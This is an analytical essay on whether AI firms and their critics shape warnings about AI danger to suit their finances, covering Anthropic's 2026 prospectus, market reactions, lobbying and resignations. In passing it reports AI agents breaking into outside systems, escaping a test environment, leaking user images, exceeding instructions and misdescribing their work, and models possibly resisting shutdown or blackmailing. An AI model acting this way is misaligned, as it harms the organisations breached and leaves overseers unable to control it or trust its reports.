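Rolfes also thought that the largest companies could use their reputation for caution to shut out smaller rivals. "They're creating a wall or a moat within this sector," he said. Rules can do this because many of their costs are the same for companies of any size. If, hypothetically, every developer had to spend $20 million a year on outside inspectors, that would be about 0.06% of the $35 billion Anthropic took in during the year to September 2026, but a fifth of the revenue of a start-up with $100 million in sales.

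Anthropic's record on legislation doesn't fit this charge well. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a hostile post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses the company of opposing independent agencies, whistleblower protections and enforcement before any harm occurs. It also accuses co-founder Jack Clark of falsely claiming that New York's RAISE Act would hurt small companies. If these allegations are right, Anthropic resisted some of the burdens that critics say it wants to place on others.

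That record is easier to reconcile with a different kind of capture, in which companies seek lenient rules. Conrad Stosz, who used to lead the federal centre that tests AI models, told the Associated Press that the companies were drawing up their own auditing standards instead of asking for more oversight from the centre. A company that wants lenient rules has reason to oppose strict ones and to propose its own first. It would still have to persuade people that some rules were necessary, and talk of danger could help with that.

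A slowdown could also protect a company that is ahead. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI through "regulatory monopolies". Amodei openly wants to keep China behind, but that isn't evidence that he made up the danger.

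Other critics object that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm AI is already doing. The linguist Emily Bender and her co-authors argued this in March 2023, in reply to an open letter calling for a pause in AI training. They wanted attention on problems such as the exploitation of workers. The columnist Michael Hiltzik, who wrote about the prospectus in the Los Angeles Times piece *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), has also made the accusation about motives. The summary of another of his columns says that apocalyptic fears "distract us from its present-day harms — just as its promoters hope".

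In a 2025 paper, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the claim that talk of existential risk distracts from AI's immediate harms. In their survey experiments with more than 10,000 people, participants who read about existential risk became more worried about it, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. This is good evidence about the public's worries, but legislators have limited time, and a hearing about extinction could still displace one about working conditions.

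Warning about danger may also help companies hire, since it appeals to idealists who want to prevent a disaster. But the AI safety specialists whom Anthropic recruited early on are hard to deceive for long, because they work inside the company. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic, denies that the warnings are marketing.

### Ninety-three pages of risks

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026. The document is 335 pages long, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. In it, Anthropic warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that models might resist being shut down or resort to blackmail. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the company also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during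 security tests.

The law explains much of this. An American company that offers shares to the public must describe the important risks, and buyers who lose money can sue if it left one out, but not if a warning turns out to be unnecessary. Lawyers therefore include every risk they can think of, and readers can learn almost nothing about the danger from a warning that the company would print either way.

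The length of a risk section is a poor guide for the same reason. Anthropic's has 69,800 words and Meta's had 15,600, but Mills also gives 50,400 for Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers and isn't known as a danger to humanity. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* compares Anthropic's 93 pages with 38 for SpaceX, which also owns an AI company. Anthropic's pages also cover hackers, computing contracts, the loss of big customers and local opposition to data centres.

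It would have been reckless for Anthropic to leave extinction out of its S-1 risk factors. Its head of alignment science had said in September that he put the chance above 10%, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, gives Amodei's own estimate as between 10% and 25%. A shareholder's lawyer could have used those figures against the company in front of a jury. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) had anticipated the problem, calling the end of civilization "a doozy of a risk factor" and trying to draft one itself.

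Nolan reports that Anthropic acknowledged concern about existential risk "within our organization". This line deserves more weight than the rest because it describes the company's present staff, and Anthropic could get into trouble if it were false. It doesn't show how many of them are concerned, or how much.

The State of AI predicted that the lawyers would describe extinction as "regulatory exposure, reputational harm and liability", and they mostly did. In its IPO filing, for example, Anthropic warned that an accident involving any company's frontier AI could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation that would hurt its business. It also warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complains that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone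 else, and proposes a second kind of prospectus for the public. He is right about that omission, but the purpose of a prospectus is to warn people who might buy the shares.

If Anthropic's warnings were meant to excite investors, they worried some of the people who advise them. Trevor Noren of Sage Road Research, an investment research firm, said small investors had "every reason to question that path", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing*. His concern was more about whether a company with misbehaving models could keep growing than about the danger to humanity. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race while admitting capability could outpace safety. Hiltzik thought the company was "playing with fire to make its billions".

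The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) came to the opposite conclusion about the same document. He considers the danger from AI very serious, and found that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treated most problems with controlling its models as ordinary engineering. He thinks it wanted to claim a great mission but also "sound as much as possible like a normal company". He and the reporters who called the warnings extraordinary can both be right, because a brief mention of human extinction is extraordinary in a prospectus but mild for a company whose chief executive thinks there is at least a one-in-ten chance of it.

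Stock analysts with a conflict of interest were most optimistic when addressing the small investors they hoped to win over. If alarm sold Anthropic's shares, we would likewise expect the company to sound most alarming when addressing people about to buy them. On Mowshowitz's reading, it sounded less alarming to those people than in its chief executive's essays. This is modest evidence against the idea that Anthropic exaggerates danger to impress investors, because securities lawyers tone down what any company tells them.

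Anthropic's prospectus contains a subtler sales pitch. Boston 25 News quotes the founders' letter to shareholders, "anything so powerful can be used for ill as well as good", and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic lists ‘existential risks to humanity’ as one of its risk factors* quotes the company's belief that "the market will reward" reliable and trustworthy AI. Together, these statements imply that AI is dangerous and that Anthropic is the safest company to buy it from. The pitch works only if customers believe in the danger, but an honest company could reasonably say the same things.

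### What founders wrote before they were rich

Several founders of AI companies warned about the danger well before they had an AI product to sell, which suggests they did not invent it as a sales pitch. Shane Legg discussed the dangers of superintelligent machines in his 2008 doctoral thesis, two years before he co-founded DeepMind. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI was founded, Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".

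In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) traces his work on AI's risks back to 2016, five years before he helped found Anthropic. He links to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper about accidents that he wrote with four others and Chris Olah, who also later helped found Anthropic. One example is a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because nobody told it not to. The paper is good evidence that Amodei and Olah cared about safety when doing so earned them little, but weaker evidence that they feared for humanity, because they and their co-authors wrote that accidents could be discussed without invoking superintelligence.

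So the founders can't have invented the worry for the stock market listings of 2026. But it is hard to say when they first had money at stake. Altman was already running a firm that invested in start-ups when he wrote his post. Within a year he had co-founded OpenAI with Elon Musk, who shared his fear and became a donor. Alarm about AI helped bring in money from the start, though at that stage the money came as donations instead of revenue.

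Founders are also an unusual sample. In 2015, many people who thought AI might be dangerous stayed away from it, and many others thought the fear was silly. Those who found the technology both frightening and irresistible were the most likely to start a company with safety in its mission statement. Their early writings show that they believed in the danger, and selection explains why people with this mix of views run the industry.

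Someone who has long believed that AI is dangerous can still exaggerate a new claim about it. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that within six to twelve months AI agents "could be capable of taking over the entire internet". He might have sincerely feared AI for ten years and still have picked the shorter of two plausible dates because it would get more attention. To find out, we would need his forecasts from the months before, preferably ones he didn't intend to publish.

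### What they tell each other

Private records count against the idea that the fear is an act. People treated the danger as real on the OpenAI founders' call in 2017 and in the Anthropic group chat after Coxon resigned, when they had no customers to persuade.

Musk's lawyers had good reason to look for evidence that Altman had faked his fears about AI to get Musk's donations, since it would have supported Musk's claim that he had been cheated. But the passages they made famous from Greg Brockman's journal were about money and control.

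Private talk isn't always candid, though. When people have joined a company because it takes danger seriously, a colleague who thinks the danger is overblown may hide that view from them as well as from the public. The 2017 records also come from OpenAI, whereas most of the recent accusations concern Anthropic. And a private record that someone is worried doesn't show whether she is as worried as she sounds in public. To find out, researchers would need to compare public estimates with private numerical ones, such as the odds that staff wrote down in internal forecasts.

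### What the warnings have cost

OpenAI took what look like the most expensive precautions of 2026. In late September it paused training of its most capable models after one of its agents escaped a secure test environment and reached the internet, and it decided not to resume training that agent's model. It also held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said this model fell short on "staying within scope and authorisation", according to Hindustan Times. OpenAI didn't need to take these steps just to sound worried, since it could have published another letter.

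But OpenAI would have had reason to stop even if everyone there dismissed the risk of extinction. Its agents had broken into the software platform Hugging Face in July. Australia's prime minister had complained at the United Nations that they had got into a government health portal, and OpenAI had to apologise for breaching Australian government websites. On the day of the pause, it admitted that its agents had leaked 53 images belonging to ChatGPT users. Another break-in could have led to lawsuits and angered governments further. GPT-6.1 Astra also exceeded its instructions and described its work badly, which would have put off customers. The pause therefore shows that OpenAI took these incidents seriously, but it is weak evidence of what its leaders think about extinction.

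Hugging Face and the Australian government, which had no interest in advertising OpenAI's models, confirmed that the break-ins had happened. The companies did not make up the trouble their agents were already causing, even if forecasts of extinction are exaggerated.

Anthropic gave up less with Amodei's essay of 12 September. He called for three steps, which The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists as outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination between governments. Anthropic committed only to the first. Ten days later it released Claude Opus 5.5, and six days after that Claude Sonnet 5.5. In its prospectus, it told investors that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models was inherent to staying at the frontier.

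Amodei had made clear that pacing did not mean halting, so none of this broke his word. It does make the essay a cheap signal. Anthropic's division of its own resources is a better guide to its priorities, and it disclosed that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety. Without knowing what its researchers could usefully have done with more, it's hard to say whether 6% is low. It is certainly not what most people would expect from a company whose leader thinks there is at least a one-in-ten chance of disaster. (Some safety work needs many people and few chips, so the figure may understate the effort.)

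The essay carried a financial risk. Amodei published it about two months before the listing, when each founder held more than 240 million shares. If it had lowered the $83 offer price by just 1%, each of them would have lost about $200 million on paper. Publishing it would be a convincing sacrifice if he expected the price to fall. But he may have expected investors to admire him or to conclude that Anthropic's technology must be astonishing, in which case he sacrificed nothing. The strength of this evidence therefore depends on how investors respond to warnings and how he expected them to respond.

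Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon has been more clearly costly. The company refused to let the government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using them, and the Department of War designated the company a national security risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September. According to Nolan, Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could lead other customers to delay purchases or buy elsewhere.

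This is good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes lose money over a principle. But the principle concerned what people might do with AI, so the episode is weak evidence about whether the company exaggerates the danger of AI escaping human control. It may also have improved Anthropic's reputation with some customers and job applicants. A sincere act can lose a company money and still bring it good publicity, so it is hard to prove that publicity was the motive.

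### What happens to share prices

Chipmakers' shares fell sharply when markets reopened on 14 September, two days after Amodei's essay, which Musk and Altman had endorsed. A fund that holds semiconductor shares closed down 5.3%, while the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, lost 0.5%, according to Asianet Newsable's *S&P 500, Nasdaq, Dow Drop On Chipmaker Weakness, Treasury Yield Pressure*. The technology-heavy Nasdaq 100 lost more than $600 billion in value over two days, then recovered after Amodei and Altman stressed that their companies would not invest less.

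Economists measure such reactions with an event study, which compares a share's movement with the movement expected from the wider market's. A crude version here, assuming that chip shares usually move twice as far as the S&P 500, attributes one percentage point of the fund's loss to the market and leaves 4.3 points unexplained. Bloomberg's *Global markets fall sharply as AI slowdown worries hit chipmakers* (2026) mentions a jump in the oil price and an approaching decision on interest rates, but these should have hurt most other shares as well.

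Investors seem to have taken the essay as news about spending. Nvidia's shares fell more than 3%, but those of Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet rose. Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*, suggests that investors were distinguishing companies that need endless spending on AI from those that could profit by cutting it. Max Kettner of the bank HSBC told Bloomberg that a slower build-out could eventually make AI companies more profitable. If investors had taken the essay as an advertisement for the power of AI, they should have bought shares in the companies that make the chips it runs on. Shares in security software companies did rise, as one would expect if the warnings reminded people of hackers.

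None of this shows how the essay affected the value of Anthropic or OpenAI, because neither was publicly traded. Shares in SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, fell by as much as 13.2% that day, according to The Straits Times' *Global AI stocks tumble as industry’s biggest names sound the alarm*. But Altman had also just announced that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, which is bad news for anyone hoping to sell shares in it. Some traders doubted that the essay would lead to anything. One told Reuters that the fall was "more of a hiccup" (*Nasdaq drags on Wall St as AI slowdown fears hammer Nvidia, chipmakers*, 2026).

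*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026), a larger study of a related question, examined share returns in the days around major model releases, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Companies whose shares tend to rise and fall with AI outperformed others over the whole period, and by more around the releases. Investors evidently like to see AI improve, so a warning that convinces them it is improving could in principle raise share prices. But the study looked at releases, so it can't show whether warnings do convince them.

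*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) sorts 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles about AI risk, published between 2016 and 2025, by kind of risk, and tests whether shares that are sensitive to each kind of news earn different returns. Only news about misinformation gave consistent results, and the paper's suggested explanation is that such news signals clearer AI policy. Investors may have given little attention to most of the dangers that AI companies talk about. But they may react differently to a warning from a company whose shares they own than to a newspaper article, and the articles appeared before the alarms of 2026.

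Anthropic's own listing is a poor test of whether warning of danger pays. Investors bought $81.3 billion of shares despite the warning, as the headline of Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) emphasises, but at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, after talk of $2 trillion. These figures could be cited to argue either that the warning helped or that it hurt, and they support neither conclusion because there was no otherwise identical company without the warning to compare.

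### What happens to sales

Anthropic warns about AI more loudly than any other company, and its sales grew from $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. The growth more likely came from customers wanting the product, especially its programming tool, Claude Code, than from the warnings. Mowshowitz reports that sales growth slowed to 45% over the third quarter of 2026, when the warnings were louder than ever. More than 500 Anthropic employees signed the July letter that quarter, and Amodei published his essay. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown to disappointing Claude models and an impressive one from OpenAI, which suggests that customers kept choosing whichever model worked best.

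That comparison is rough, because the essay appeared less than three weeks before the quarter ended and large companies take months to change suppliers. An experiment would be better. Researchers could show several hundred purchasing managers the same test results for a new model and ask what each would pay for it. One group would see only the results, a second would also see the developer's warning about catastrophe, and a third would instead see a narrower warning, for instance that the model is unusually good at finding flaws in software. A bank might pay more for that model and less for one that might resist being shut down, in which case only some kinds of danger would be worth advertising.

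## Do investors and technology firms dismiss danger because it pays?

Many of the people who accuse AI companies of exaggerating danger would lose money if the public believed the warnings. One is Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, whose chips most AI companies use to train their models. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, he said there was a "0% chance" that the world would end by 2030, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*. *'They must be doing it for ulterior reasons'* (Hong, 2026) quotes him as saying that the warnings made no sense to him given who was making them, so there had to be a hidden motive. The same suspicion applies to Huang, given Nvidia's financial interest in AI.

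The table sets the best-known dismissive positions beside what their holders have at stake.

| Who | Main argument | Stake |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | Talk of extinction is unscientific, and existing law can deal with unsafe products | About 3.6% of Nvidia, worth roughly $190 billion in September 2026 |
| Marc Andreessen, Andreessen Horowitz | AI is software with no desires of its own, and losing to China is the bigger risk | A share of the profits from his firm's AI investments |
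| David Sacks, Craft Ventures | Companies spread fear to get rules that favour them | Hundreds of investments with some link to AI |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Companies that neglect safety will lose customers, so nobody needs to slow down | Control of Meta and a large block of its shares |
| Yann LeCun, AMI Labs | Language models are too limited to threaten humanity | A company founded to build an alternative to them |

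### The chip seller

Huang compares AI to air travel, where safety takes constant work but passengers needn't be afraid, according to Whiteside's *How Jensen Huang sees AI safety, innovation*. He wants prosecutors and courts to apply existing laws on break-ins and faulty products first, and legislators to add new ones only where a gap appears. He told the journalist Ezra Klein that if companies could not contain their experiments, "we have to shut the labs down", as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO says 'we have to shut the labs down'* reports. He also supported outside auditors in that interview, according to Dina's *'Don't ship the product'* (2026).

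This position is reasonable for most dangers. But liability law makes companies pay after the harm, which is little use if the harm bankrupts the company or leaves nobody to sue it. Airlines also became safe partly because investigators studied decades of crashes.

Huang owns 3.6% of Nvidia, according to Outlook India's *I’m Going To Be A Better CEO*, and CBS News put the company's value at $5.3 trillion. When Nvidia's shares fell by more than 3% after Amodei's essay, Huang lost nearly $6 billion on paper. CBS News asked why Americans should trust him, given his company's incentives. He replied that Nvidia's success depended on the industry selling safe products. That is true of dangers customers would notice, such as an agent that leaks their files, but less so of a remote danger that would fall mainly on people who don't buy chips.

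Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, points out that weeks before the "0%" interview, Huang had said companies should pace themselves if they felt out of control. His tone hardened just after Nvidia's shares fell, which looks suspicious, but he had already told Axios (2026) in July that talk of the end of humanity was "complete nonsense", and he repeated the advice about pacing after the interview. That advice is compatible with his forecast because it covers what companies should do if the forecast is wrong.

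Some evidence also suggests that Huang's doubts are sincere. thezvi, who owns Nvidia shares but does not share Huang's view, argues in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* that Huang missed the chance to invest early in Anthropic mostly because he did not foresee how powerful AI would become or how much computing it would need. Google and Amazon invested instead, and Anthropic built its models largely on their chips. If Huang had secretly expected superintelligence, he would have had a strong financial reason to invest. The evidence is limited because Nvidia was also short of spare cash at the time, and because underestimating demand for a technology is different from underestimating its dangers.

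Huang was out of his job for 11 days in November 2026 after resigning over his private life, according to WPXI's *Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia caps a comeback bid*. That was too short a break to test whether the job shaped his views on risk, especially since he remained one of Nvidia's largest shareholders and was hoping to come back.

### Venture capital

Andreessen Horowitz has invested in OpenAI, Elon Musk's xAI and the French company Mistral. Venture firms like it usually raise money in funds that last about ten years, and keep about a fifth of the profit. Suppose a fund invests $100 million in an AI company and sells its stake for $1 billion after ten years. The fund earns a return of 26% a year, and the firm keeps $180 million. If a pause delayed the sale by three years, the return would fall to 19% a year even if the price stayed the same, whereas a catastrophe could cost the fund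 no more than the $100 million it invested.

That gives Andreessen a motive, but he has had money in software since he co-founded the browser company Netscape in 1994, so there is no earlier, disinterested period with which to compare his current views. People who already think new technology nearly always turns out well are presumably more likely to become venture capitalists, much as the Canadian advisers believed in expensive funds before they earned anything from selling them.

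Sacks moved from Craft Ventures, the venture firm he founded, to advising President Trump on AI. In November 2025 the New York Times reported that he still had 708 technology investments, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. Sacks called the article a "nothing burger" and said his side had already refuted its accusations in detail. His spokeswoman said that he had followed the ethics rules, which required him to sell some holdings and let him keep others, and that the job had cost him money.

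The figure of 449 counts companies and does not show what the stakes are worth. Many start-ups that pitch themselves as AI companies rent models from OpenAI or Anthropic. A safety rule for frontier developers would barely affect a start-up that sells payroll software, though it would still suffer if the AI boom ended. *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a profile by the campaign group Revolving Door Project, accuses Sacks of steering policy to benefit the industry. Hashim (2026), in *Innovation Council's directors include execs at David Sacks' VC firm*, found that two of the three directors of a political group that campaigns against AI regulation are senior executives at Craft. Neither shows what Sacks believes. In August 2025 he wrote on X that the "doomer narratives" were wrong because the leading models were closely matched and none was pulling away from the rest. That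 is a fair reply to people who predicted that one would pull far ahead, but several evenly matched companies could all lose control of their agents.

### Reasons that would stand without the money

In his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen argued that fear of AI is a category error, because a program is mathematics and code that people build and control, and it will no more come alive and want to kill anyone than a toaster will. This answers only the crudest version of the fear, because software can do damage in pursuit of a task it was given without being alive, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face in 2026.

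He also described the fear as the latest of many panics over new technology. An earlier example from AI is GPT-2, a text generator that would now seem feeble. OpenAI withheld the full version in February 2019 because it feared misuse, then released it that November after finding no strong evidence of misuse. People who remember this have a reason unrelated to money to discount the next warning.

A record of false alarms is a reason to be calm about the next alarm, but it doesn't show that the danger is zero. A simple rule from the mathematician Laplace estimates the chance that the next alarm is real as (alarms that came true + 1) ÷ (all alarms + 2). After 20 false alarms and no true ones, the chance is 1 in 22, or about 4.5%. Lists of past alarms can also be selective. They tend to leave out asbestos and leaded petrol, where the alarm was justified and the industry denied it for decades.

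Andreessen called Chinese dominance of AI the greatest risk of all. Huang told Axios that overreacting to AI would weaken America's competitive edge. Many people with no financial stake in AI share this worry, and it is a serious argument against an American pause that China ignored. But it fits poorly with Huang's opposition to American bans on selling chips to China. He says every chip company should "compete for the world", and others who hold his view argue that it is safer for China to depend on American technology than to develop its own. They may be right, but one might expect someone who feared a Chinese lead above all else to hesitate before selling China chips, and both of Huang's positions would increase Nvidia's sales.

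Distrust of regulation is the most widely shared of these reasons, and many libertarians held it before they had heard of AI. Andreessen's essay adds the argument that AI safety researchers are "paid to be doomers", so readers should discount their statements accordingly. He also accused companies of wanting rules that shut out rivals. By his own standard, readers should discount even more heavily what a venture capitalist writes about regulating his investments.

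### When the stake changed

LeCun's change of employer is better evidence than a comparison of motives. He joined Facebook, now Meta, in 2013 to set up its AI research lab, and left in late 2025 to found AMI Labs. The new company raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion, according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026). It is developing "world models", which are meant to learn how the physical world behaves and predict the results of their own actions.

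Yann LeCun's opinion of extinction risk has not noticeably changed. In 2019, while at Meta, he co-wrote a Scientific American article, *Don't Fear the Terminator*, which argued that a machine would not want to dominate people unless someone built it to. In 2026 he said he had "zero concerns" about human extinction and called Amodei "deluded", according to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026).

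This consistency is less informative than it looks, because both jobs gave LeCun the same incentive. Meta wanted to build powerful AI without alarming anyone, and so does AMI. He would have had trouble raising a billion dollars to build human-level AI if he had concluded that it was likely to kill people.

His doubts about language models are a better test. Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026) quotes him telling students in Paris that such models are very limited and not a viable path to human-like intelligence. His company now uses that argument as its sales pitch, but he published the outline of his alternative in 2022. The next year, while Meta was spending heavily on language models, he called them an "off-ramp" on the road to human-level AI. He told the VivaTech conference that Meta became less hospitable to his project as it tried to catch up with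 competitors. It would be wrong to say that his stake in the company produced the belief, because he already held it when it was inconvenient and acquired the stake later.

LeCun's doubts about language models also do little to justify his calm about AI in general, because AMI's systems are designed to overcome those models' limits. He hopes they will plan, reason and perhaps reach human intelligence. He separately argues that engineers can give such systems built-in objectives that keep them obedient. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with him, find this argument much less convincing, and Hinton was most outspoken about it after he left Google.

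Zuckerberg still runs Meta, but its plans have changed, and so has what he says about risk. In 2017 he called people who "drum up these doomsday scenarios" irresponsible. In July 2024 he argued that releasing AI models for anyone to download would make the world safer, and noted that Meta, unlike its rivals, did not depend on selling access to models. A year later, after he had begun hiring researchers on enormous pay packages to pursue superintelligence, he wrote that it would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released. He voiced this concern just as Meta's spending gave it a commercial reason to keep its best work to itself. More capable models are also a good reason for caution, so the timing can't show which mattered more. It does show that a commercial interest can make an executive sound more worried as well as less.

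Business Today's *‘If you’re not confident... don’t release it’* reports that Zuckerberg said in September 2026 that "any lab that doesn't focus on alignment will fall behind". On this view the market will ensure safety, and it will for faults that customers can detect before they buy.

### Investors on both sides

An investor can think a founder's fears about AI are silly and still expect the founder to make money. Some invest in both founders who worry about the danger and founders who dismiss it. Nvidia committed $10 billion to Anthropic in late 2025 and has also invested in LeCun's AMI Labs. Andreessen Horowitz has backed Ilya Sutskever's new company, Safe Superintelligence, whose premise is that safety work must come first in developing superintelligence.

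Google and Amazon hold the largest outside stakes in Anthropic. *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Google held about 14% in June and was contractually limited to 15%, while estimates of Amazon's stake ranged from the mid to high teens. Investors then valued Anthropic at $965 billion, which made each stake worth around $135 billion or more. Amazon has a second financial interest because Anthropic has promised to spend over $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud services in the next decade.

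Google owns DeepMind, yet its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in a 2025 podcast that the underlying risk of AI causing human extinction was fairly high, though he was optimistic that humanity would rise to the challenge. This suggests that owning AI shares is not enough to make people dismiss danger. How a slowdown would affect their business seems to predict these executives' statements better than how much AI they own. Nvidia would suffer if everyone in the AI race bought fewer chips, whereas Alphabet could save money by building less. This pattern comes from a handful of firms, though, and personality could easily account for it.

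### What the money has bought

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, state senator Scott Wiener's bill to require developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to write safety plans, submit to outside audits and keep the ability to shut their models down. Meta and the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz lobbied against it. Andreessen Horowitz said it was defending start-ups. Few start-ups train models that expensive, but many build on models that Meta gives away, and Meta might have stopped giving them away if it faced liability for what others did with them.

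OpenAI and Google also opposed the bill, while more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies signed a letter supporting it. Anthropic obtained amendments and then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Companies that warned of catastrophe and investors who laughed at the idea were lobbying on the same side, so opposition to a safety law is a poor guide to what anyone believes about the danger. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, saying it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them. How much the lobbying influenced him is unknown.

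In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and others launched Leading the Future, a super PAC, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It wants one national framework for AI in place of separate state laws, according to Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that the network said it raised $125 million in 2025. Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife Anna gave $25 million, and Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz gave $12.5 million each that year. Brockman backed out of giving another $25 million in September 2026, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

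The committee's main rival was Public First, which favours stricter rules. Its advocacy arm raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives the November results, with two races still undecided. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates for Congress won. Public First spent over $63 million, and 10 of its 17 won, including Wiener.

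The first success rate is higher mainly because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, some with little record on AI. The group lost most of its competitive races. In South Carolina, it and an allied committee spent more than $4 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator who lost in a state Trump had won by 18 points.

Leading the Future's best-known victory was over Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law and lost a Democratic primary for Congress in June. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, but Public First spent $15 million supporting him. The side with more AI money lost, so it is hard to credit the result to spending. Some of the advertisements against Bores attacked him for having worked at Palantir, a data company that works for the immigration authorities. Joe Lonsdale, one of Leading the Future's donors, co-founded Palantir. The donors were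 evidently willing to fund any message that might work, whether or not they agreed with it.

The donations are weak evidence of what the donors believe, because they are small compared with the money at stake. The Brockmans' $25 million is about one-twelfth of 1% of Greg Brockman's holding in OpenAI, and would pay for itself if it raised the value of that holding by the same fraction. He could think AI extremely dangerous and still find the donation worthwhile, particularly if he also thought that 50 different state laws would make nobody safer. Anthropic's $40 million is just as ambiguous, since strict rules could both address Amodei's fears and benefit his company.

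Investors' communications with their own backers would be more revealing. So would the internal memo a venture firm normally writes when it buys into a company like Safe Superintelligence, which covers why the business might succeed and what could go wrong. If partners who mock the danger in public treated it as a serious possibility in these memos, they would be telling two audiences different things, as the stock analysts did. If the memos were as dismissive as the essays, the partners would look sincere, although their financial stake might still have influenced their views.

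## What do resignations and whistleblower accounts show?

Resignations from AI companies are often public, unlike venture firms' internal memos, which few outsiders read. People who resign frequently give up money, and some explain their decision. They are useful sources on how a financial stake affects belief, because they have held one and given up at least part of it.

If a financial stake in an AI company keeps people from worrying about AI, they should grow more worried after they leave and sell their shares. If it only keeps them from speaking, they should voice worries they had all along once they leave. But people who resign over safety were already worried enough to resign, so much of any change of mind must have happened while they still had the job.

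### Kokotajlo's refusal to sign

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher at OpenAI, left in April 2024. He wrote that he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work).

In its exit papers, OpenAI (2024) told people who resigned that they had to sign a release within 60 days to keep their vested equity. Signers promised not to make disparaging statements likely to harm the company's reputation, and to keep the terms secret "now and forever". OpenAI could take the equity back from anyone who broke these promises. Signers could still give information to government agencies.

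Kokotajlo refused to sign. He estimated that the equity made up at least 85% of his family's wealth and later valued it at about $1.7 million, so losing it would have left them with roughly $300,000. He said he wanted to be free to criticise OpenAI, although he wasn't sure yet what he would say and was a bit scared of media attention.

His willingness to give up money by refusing to sign is evidence mainly of how much he valued the freedom to criticise, since someone equally afraid of AI could have resigned, signed and kept the money. Signing would also have hurt him professionally. In an online discussion of his decision, one participant argued that people bound by a non-disparagement agreement with a major AI company should not lead AI safety organisations or work on policy.

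Kokotajlo worried about AI before he had a stake in OpenAI. In 2020, about two years before he joined the company, he published an essay on what the Spanish and Portuguese conquests might teach us about a takeover by AI. He told a reporter that he had joined with substantial hope that OpenAI would behave more responsibly as AGI approached, but that he gradually lost trust in its leaders. He lost that trust while most of his family's wealth was in OpenAI equity, so a large stake does not always prevent someone from reaching an unwelcome conclusion about the company.

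### What OpenAI changed

Vox exposed the exit terms on 17 May 2024 and followed up with documents showing how OpenAI enforced them. In two cases the exit documents expired after seven days. When one former employee refused to sign and found a lawyer, OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel his shares and instead warned that he could not sell them in future tender offers. According to Vox, most former employees gave in.

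Sam Altman apologised the day after the first report, saying he hadn't known about the provision and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. But Vox had obtained documents, signed by Altman in April 2023, that gave the company wide powers to cancel former employees' equity or stop them selling it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, acknowledged that the provision dated from 2019.

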